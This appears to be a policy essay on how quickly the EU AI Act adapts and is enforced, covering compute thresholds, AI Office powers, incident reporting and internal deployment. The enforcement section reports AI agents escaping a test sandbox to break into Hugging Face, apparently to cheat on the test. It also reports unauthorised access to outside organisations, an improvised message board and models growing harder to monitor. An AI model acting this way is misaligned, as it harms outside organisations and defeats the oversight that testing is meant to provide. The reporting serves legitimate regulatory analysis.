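The American examples in the University of Exeter's summary mostly concern deepfakes, election integrity, content labels and individual rights. In these areas the harm is visible and a state can respond after it appears. The examples are good evidence that specific laws work well for specific harms, but much weaker evidence about the most capable models, where waiting for a clear danger may mean waiting too long. Enforceable rules may also go unenforced. *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, an earlier conference abstract by Harcourt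 and colleagues, was more cautious and argued that much would depend on how the EU implemented and enforced the Act.

### Who controls the updates?

Nearly every technique that makes a law faster to update takes decisions away from elected legislators. Tekla Emborg replies that Parliament and the Council keep a veto. This answers the concern for Annex III, but less well for standards and codes, which neither institution votes on, although a standard may settle what "effective" human oversight means for millions of people. A better answer is to keep the choices about values in the statute. The AI Act mostly does this, because only legislators can ban a practice or open a new high-risk area. Some of its slowness is therefore deliberate, and removing it would weaken democratic control.

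Companies complain that vague rules are hard to apply and that changeable rules are hard to plan for. Anyone who had spent money preparing for the original date also got little in return after the 2026 postponement. Skladany replies that a law can change and still be predictable if it announces in advance the conditions for changing it. This seems right for scheduled reviews and published triggers, but it does not help a company that has to guess what a general duty means today. That company is still better off with a late guideline than with none.

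Delegation also gives industry more influence, because companies know the technology best and can afford to send people to every meeting. Management-based rules go further and let companies write the first draft of their own obligations. The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that the regime for the most capable models would rely entirely on companies' own reports of how they reduced risk. It called for mandatory outside evaluations and a foresight unit in the AI Office to prepare for future models. The EU partly offsets industry's influence with a scientific panel of 60 experts who can warn the AI Office about systemic risks. According to Uuk, these experts must not have ties to AI providers.

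The remaining objection is that voluntary rules bind only the companies that accept them. Skladany raises it about developers' "if-then" commitments, which are promises to add a particular safeguard once a model has a particular capability. These commitments do not cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let each company decide for itself what is sufficient. The Code of Practice partly answers this objection, because Article 55 binds signatories and non-signatories alike, and both can be fined. But the detailed measures are in the Code, not the statute, so the Commission has to prove that a non-signatory failed to assess and reduce systemic risk under Article 55's general terms. That requires much more evidence about the model and the company's internal conduct than showing that a signatory missed a specific measure.

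## Why do compute thresholds go out of date?

Negotiators settled on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when at most a handful of models had reached it. Developers have since spent far more on training and learned to get more out of each operation. Higher spending is a reason to raise the threshold, but better methods are a reason to lower it, so people who agree that the figure is outdated can disagree about which way to move it.

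### Why legislators chose compute

A law on dangerous models has to identify them before they do harm, and training compute is useful for this because a developer can calculate it in advance. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is to estimate compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give simplicity as the main advantage of using compute, since one number covers both model size and the amount of data.

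Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, adds that auditors can check the compute figure afterwards and compare it across companies. Compute also used to track capability fairly well. When legislators drafted the Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model.

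The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as a first filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, such as testing, which then helps decide which safeguards a model needs. On this view, a slightly outdated threshold does little harm, because a harmless model that crosses it mainly faces a round of tests. The AI Act relies on its threshold more heavily, because crossing it subjects a model's provider to all the systemic-risk duties unless the provider wins an exemption.

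### How Article 51 works

Legally, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that it does. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they may have to notify the Commission before a run starts.

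The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is well behind the best models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk that they are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

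The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

EU legislators expected the AI Act's compute threshold to go out of date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. But the words "when necessary" leave the timing to the Commission, whose guidelines describe the provision as more a power than a duty.

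The capability test changes as the technology advances, even if the compute threshold does not. A company that trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 can fairly argue that the model is far behind the most advanced ones, and the company should get an exemption. Rebuttal therefore corrects a threshold that covers too many models, but only one model at a time.

The correction is much weaker for a model that the threshold misses. Legally, a model that matches the best ones poses systemic risk whatever its training compute, and its provider has the corresponding duties once the model reaches that level. But the provider must notify the Commission only if the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and for a newly trained model, only the 10^25 threshold can trigger that presumption until a delegated act adds another criterion. The provider could therefore say nothing, and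 the Commission would have to find the model itself.

### More models cross the line

According to Epoch AI, pre-training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold over three years. A developer that trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and kept up with the trend would now be using about 10^27, and developers with less money would be passing 10^25 a few years after it did.

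By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI writes in its own projections that lawmakers who set a fixed amount of compute will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the amount over time.

The number of models somewhat overstates the burden, because one company may release a dozen and the Commission lets it develop some safeguards once for all of them. But the category was supposed to single out the most advanced models, and it cannot do that if it contains two hundred.

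### Equal capability takes less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. To measure it, researchers have to compare models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It estimates that efficiency increases about sixfold a year. Older estimates were closer to threefold.

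If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 takes

10^25 / *r*^*t*

after *t* years. The same arithmetic gives the time until a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25, which is log 10 / log *r* years.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 in December 2023 | Time for a requirement of 10^26 to fall to 10^25 |
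|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer could match the best model of December 2023 with just 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than half of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission's guidelines use as the sign that a model is general-purpose at all. On compute alone, the Commission would not expect such a model to fall under the chapter on general-purpose models, though it can still include the model if it is in fact general. At threefold a year, the compute needed would not drop below 10^23 FLOP until early 2028.

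The last column is more important, because few people now worry about a chatbot as good as the best of 2023. Suppose that real help with a serious cyberattack first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Within 15 to 25 months, a developer could build an equally helpful model without crossing the European threshold. The most advanced models would have improved by then, so the newer model would probably not have "high-impact capabilities" either. It would be just as useful to an attacker, though the victims might have better defences. Lowering the threshold would not fully solve this, because "high-impact capabilities" are defined relative to the most advanced models, while the danger depends partly on what a model can do regardless of how it compares with others. To cover the newer model, the Commission would have to designate it for its likely impact.

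These figures hold only if the rate stays constant and other developers learn the new methods. The rate could well rise if AI takes over more of the research, and the leading companies try to keep their methods secret. "Equal capability" also means equal scores on benchmarks, which may not measure the skill that makes a model dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Davidson (2026) explains why it may not in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, the same design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If many real improvements behave like this, a rate measured on large runs overstates how far the requirement falls, and the middle row of the table is too low.

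The sixtyfold rate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of these models are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with less. The objection seems right, at least against using the figure as a general rate. A training run of 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP uses about 2,000 times less compute than developers typically use for a model with only one billion parameters, and nobody has matched the best model of 2023 with close to that little compute.

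### What a total of operations misses

The Commission could keep up with better pre-training by lowering the threshold every year or two. Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is that developers now use compute in ways that do not contribute equally to capability.

Reasoning training, the extra stage that produces reasoning models, is the best example of a large gain in capability from little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Under a law that simply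 adds up operations, o1's extra training would have counted as a small change.

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Most compute rules count only the student's training, according to Epoch AI, although the student could not have performed so well without the teacher. Rules also differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. The AI Act counts it, while President Biden's executive order did not.

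Developers and users can also improve a model's results after training. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to models that use more computing power while they produce an answer. Neither this nor giving the model a web browser or a place to run code raises the training total. Two customers can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, depending on what they pay for and what they connect it to, and a threshold fixed on the day of release cannot reflect that difference.

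### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Until recently, outsiders could say little about how much these effects mattered at the frontier, because developers keep their training compute secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

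*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes the later stages of training, so the models are not below the 10^26 FLOP threshold merely because the company left out reasoning training. The statement is also consistent with what Anthropic said in March 2025, in a note on Willison's blog (2025): Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, and future models would be much bigger. Later models may well have been bigger, but most evidently stayed below that threshold.

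This matters most for laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations, such as California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but on Kaplan's figures this duty would not cover most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic probably still has to meet the law's duties on companies, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above 10^26 and that several versions of Opus are below it. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would have neither kind of duty, even if one of its models were the best in the world.

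Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some capable models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 53 with that figure as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he admits he does not know their numbers.

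David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a 10^25 FLOP cutoff. He argued in late November that it would be about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that its costs would favor well-funded laboratories over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the first argument, since some frontier models turn out to be less than ten times above the proposed cutoff. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but it supports exempting small companies, and raising the compute threshold is a poor way to do that because efficient large companies also fall below it.

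### The dispute over the European figure

In Europe, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already has such a mechanism, so the disagreement was presumably about how well it works. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider simplification of digital law.

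The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six studies that October. Their subjects included training compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, a model's reach and ways of identifying high-impact capabilities, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission has therefore had research on both the compute threshold and its possible replacements for more than a year.

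In an internal list from February 2026, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the order, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The criteria seem to deserve the higher priority, because a new threshold will go out of date like the old one, whereas better criteria would help the Commission find capable models that used little compute.

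Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments were asking it to and tens of models were about to cross it. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold or publicly designated any model below it.

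A delegated act was supposed to be the quick way to keep this threshold current, but more than sixteen months have passed since the plan to brief governments became public, about twice as long as the whole Digital Omnibus took. Procedure cannot explain most of that time. The Commission has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and either choice has drawbacks. When companies near the threshold plan their next training run, they want to know where it will be. Bertuzzi also describes this tension between adaptability and predictability.

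The delay may have prevented a mistake. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 last year, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and Anthropic would not have had to notify the Commission about them. There is still a good case for exempting weaker models above 10^25, but making the presumption easier to rebut would do that with less risk of exempting the strong ones too.

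### What could replace compute?

Capability tests are the obvious alternative to compute thresholds, because the Act is ultimately concerned with capability. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether its training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. Tests also reflect the benefits of distillation and reasoning training without anyone having to count them. But a company can't test a model until it exists, and every developer would need to run the tests just to find out whether the law applies. Models also detect some tests, and their scores depend on the tools and computing time the tester gives them. In 2025 the Commission thought it infeasible to list all the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, but it left open using benchmarks later.

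Pre-training loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text during training, might avoid some of this because it falls as the model improves, whether through more compute or better methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. It would therefore not have reflected most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

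Kumar and Manning examine a simpler fix, defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, rather than a growing number. But this would make it easier for efficient models to escape the law. One company's enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone, and an efficient model like those Kaplan describes could lose its coverage without having changed.

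Other proposals regulate the company. American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, while the EU uses a lower compute threshold and can also designate models below it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and a capability threshold might follow.

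Revenue and research spending do not fall when algorithms improve, so thresholds based on them should cover the largest developers for longer than a compute threshold would. They also exempt the small companies Sacks is worried about. But a small company's model can be just as dangerous. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, more of the developers who can reach it will have less than $500 million in revenue, and some of them will publish their models' weights.

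Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that meet both the compute test and one of the financial tests, so it misses those companies. A legislature could instead cover any developer that meets one of several criteria, and keep the first duty light. A developer above 10^25 FLOP, or above a certain level of research spending, would have to test its best models and report the results, and only those results would trigger the expensive duties. This is close to the role Heim and Koessler proposed for compute, and it would make setting the threshold correctly less important. A small developer with a very efficient method could still go unnoticed, so the regulator would need the power to designate its model and some way of learning that the model exists.

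## How quickly can the European regulator find out and act?

Even a well-written duty changes little if a company can ignore it without anyone noticing. Enforcement is the last stage of regulatory lag. For general-purpose models, this stage began on 2 August 2025, when the duties started to apply. For the first year, the Commission could ask developers questions but could not make them answer. By early December 2026, it had gone no further than formal requests for information in its two most prominent cases, which concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

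### From a question to a fine

WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists what the AI Office has been able to do since 2 August 2026. In roughly the order in which the office would use them, its powers are:

1. *Information requests.* The provider must answer questions and hand over documents. A refusal or an inaccurate answer can itself lead to a fine.
2. *Evaluations.* The provider must give access to the model for testing.
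3. *Orders.* The office can require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
4. *Market removal.* In serious cases, the office can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. *Fines.* The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, that means the percentage.

Before using its formal powers, the office prefers to hold informal talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", about how a company meets its duties. It turns to those powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns.

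The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers how a provider gives access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts. It also lets a company see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. These rights add months to a case, but a court would probably overturn a fine imposed without them.

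The Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of how long the process can take. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. If a case about the incidents of summer 2026 took as long, the fine would come around the end of 2028. The Commission could order a fix much sooner.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exemption probably matters less than it seems, because developers replace their best models quickly.

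### Staff and outside experts

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July, but the lower figure may just reflect a different way of counting.

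METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, which suggests that the unit's 36 people could run about fourteen such studies at once if they did nothing else and every company cooperated as Anthropic did. That is enough to look closely at the handful of leading developers, but not at every model above the compute threshold, of which there were already more than 30 in mid-2025.

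Numbers are only part of the problem, because the AI Office also seems to be still working out some of its methods. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, but the European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that it is asking outside experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the most capable models.

The AI Office can also draw on the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, two months before the powers began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and most work in universities. The panel needs a simple majority to send an alert about a model. One third of the members can ask the office to demand information from a developer, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that the office may refuse.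 The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and models becoming harder to monitor. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society, on the same day as the panel. Applications had closed in September 2025, and by spring, 35 organisations and researchers were complaining about the wait, although appointing members required neither a new statute nor access to a model.

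### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. They reached the internet and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and Forbes Romania covered it on 22 July in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (Pană, 2026), eleven days before the AI Office would get its enforcement powers. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

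The AI Office learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI reported it. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and this part of the law worked even before the Commission could fine anyone for failing to report.

It worked less well for two other incidents. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not formally reported the incident. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The company replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they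 had tried to exploit a security flaw.

OpenAI may not have broken the law. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. An attempted intrusion that damages nothing may fall outside this definition, even if it reveals a dangerous capability. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, however, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

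The duty to report is weakest for near misses, which are the most useful incidents to know about because they come before the damage. This is a serious gap for an agency that depends on early warnings. The Commission could narrow it without amending the Act by publishing guidelines on what counts as serious. In the meantime, it has opened other channels. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems.

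### Requests in August, October and November

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the office's earlier approach very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

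Three weeks is fast, but these were general questions to many companies. Responding to the incidents took longer. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about them, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On the same day Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the office's requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

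Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to the two companies in a summary of the month's news on 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. (These may be a second round of questions or a fuller account of the October requests, since later coverage mentions only October.)

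The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it could open them in December, though the decision may slip to January. Officially, the Commission has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies. Months after the incidents became public, it still had to ask the companies whether their agents had hit any organisation in the EU, which suggests that an outside authority can find out little by itself.

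### Access to Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of how soon a government can examine a new model. In spring 2026 the company withheld the model from public release because of its skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a detailed assessment of the model's cyber capabilities within six days. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Anthropic briefed Commission officials on the technical details and risks, and that Parliament invited the company to a hearing.

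By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access. ENISA got access to a later model, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (10 September 2026).

The six days and the three months concern different models, so they are only a rough measure of how far the Commission is behind the British institute. In spring, however, the institute had tested the model, while the Commission had only heard about it. No law entitled the UK to access, but it had expert testers and a developer willing to work with them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, whose argument the newsletter summarises, points out that this access depends on the developer's goodwill, and recommends combining British expertise with European legal powers.

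ENISA, as a cybersecurity agency, can use its access to the model to find weaknesses in European networks before attackers do, but checking whether Anthropic has assessed and reduced the model's risks is the AI Office's job. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models that the Act covers. It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that a company shares only with chosen partners, or with nobody.

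### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company can also choose never to release a model, for instance if it keeps its best one to help with its own research. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If the AI Act does not apply to such a model, the Commission may lack authority over the model most involved in an incident.

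*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering internal use. Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and thinks the Act covers much internal use.

The case against coverage starts with Article 2. For AI *systems*, it applies to providers who place them on the EU market or put them into service, and the definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. For general-purpose *models*, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Legislators who wanted to cover a company's own use of its models could easily have repeated the other phrase. Other provisions point the same way:

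- The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development.
- Recital 97 dates a provider's obligations from the moment the model is on the market.

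One reply is that "placing on the market" is broader than it sounds. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The Commission's guide to EU product law treats any business-related context as commercial, and its guidelines on general-purpose models list use in "internal processes" as an example. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

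Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Employees usually use a model as part of an AI system, with tools and permission to run code. If a company gives that system to its staff in Dublin, it has arguably put the system into service for its own use in the Union. On Pistillo's reading of Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

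Recital 97 also contains an exemption that both sides can cite. Providers are free of the duties for models when they use their own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's invoices would qualify, but one that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might well count as essential to that product.

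All these arguments are much weaker if the company uses the model only in California. The definitions refer to use "in the Union" or "on the Union market", and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret either phrase. Article 2(1)(c) covers a foreign company if people use its system's output in the Union, for example if researchers in San Francisco send an AI-written analysis to colleagues in Paris. But that article refers to systems, and the duties on systemic risk apply to models. A model is probably outside the Act if neither it nor its output leaves an American data centre.

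The Commission can get around part of this problem because the Code of Practice interprets the duty to reduce systemic risk as covering a model's entire life, including development before release. A developer that sells a model in Europe may therefore have to answer for how it tested that model. Stan reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on two models, one of which was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The Commission could build a case on Sol without deciding whether the Act covers the internal research model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned this because both companies were running tests at the time. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the Act's reach as the central question in these cases.

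California's SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The European Commission can publish its own interpretation of the AI Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice or an amendment can settle what the Act means.

### Inspecting a company abroad

Even if the Court decides that the Act covers internal models, the AI Office would still have to find out about them. It can ask an American developer for documents and access, and it can fine the developer if the answers are false. It cannot send officials into an office in San Francisco without the consent of the company or the US government. A request also doesn't help much if the AI Office doesn't know which model to ask about.

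In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three organisations (including the Future Society and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The power to check claims seems more urgent, because a fine requires evidence of a breach.

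Market removal would also have no effect on a model that was never on the market. The Commission's leverage over internal use comes from the products the same company sells in Europe and from fines based on its worldwide turnover. Neither would give it much leverage over a developer with no European business.

### National authorities

National authorities are further behind than the AI Office. Governments had to name them by 2 August 2025, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus partly because of delays in doing so. Their largest task, enforcing the postponed rules for high-risk uses, begins sixteen months after the Commission gained its powers over models. The AI Office is still drafting a template that certain users of high-risk systems will need for assessing the effects on fundamental rights, and is taking comments on it until January 2027.

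The postponement hides some of the delay, since an authority cannot be late in enforcing a rule that does not yet apply. But the bans on certain practices already apply, so residents of a country without a working authority have no national regulator to enforce them.

### Where the time went

More staff would shorten some of the delays of 2026 and have no effect on others.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
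|---|---|---|
| Model duties apply, but the Commission cannot enforce them | 12 months, to 2 August 2026 | Design of the law |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems; outsiders reveal it | About 4 months, to 11 September | Access to information, and an unclear duty to report |
| Partners get Mythos 5; ENISA gets it | 3 months | Access on the developer's terms |
| Press reports the Hugging Face break-in; Commission demands details | 79 days at most, to 9 October | No powers for the first 11 days, then insufficient voluntary documents |
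| Commission demands details; no decision yet on an investigation | At least 58 days, to 6 December | Unclear: staff, legal doubts or political will |

The longest delay was the year that legislators deliberately gave companies and the AI Office to get used to the duties before anybody faced a fine. That was reasonable for a new law, but it meant the Commission had only a briefing on Mythos Preview while the British had test results, and had no power to demand anything when the Hugging Face story broke.

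The delay before the October demands was partly a choice. On 3 August, the AI Office could have sent both companies compulsory questions about the incidents. It may have thought that voluntary cooperation would bring answers sooner, which is why it prefers dialogue. If so, the attempt took some weeks and the voluntary documents were not enough. Dialogue works best when a company wants to explain itself, but a company that may face a fine has reasons to explain as little as possible.

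Political will is the hardest cause of delay to identify from outside, because a hesitant regulator and a careful one both take their time. Brussels is seeking American support for a global agreement on AI, which could make it reluctant to fine American companies, but there is no public evidence that this has delayed either case. Two months is also a short time to examine technical answers about a new kind of incident under a law that no court has interpreted. If the Commission has still not decided by the spring, a shortage of powers will no longer explain the delay. The more likely explanations will be doubts about whether the Act covers internal testing, or reluctance to test that question in court.

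## Do developers apply European rules worldwide, split their products or stay away?

A developer that wants European customers can follow the European rules everywhere, sell Europeans a separate version, or keep the product out of Europe. If many developers choose to comply everywhere, EU law spreads without other governments copying it, which is called the de facto Brussels effect. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler notes that EU politicians cited this effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly. He gives an example from data protection, where many websites ask visitors from every country for consent to cookies because one process is simpler to run than two.

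### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her account, a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, and stricter rules than others. The companies it regulates must also be unable to escape the rules by moving, and must find it expensive to make a separate version of a product for that jurisdiction. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted these conditions to AI when the Commission's proposal had no duties for general-purpose models.

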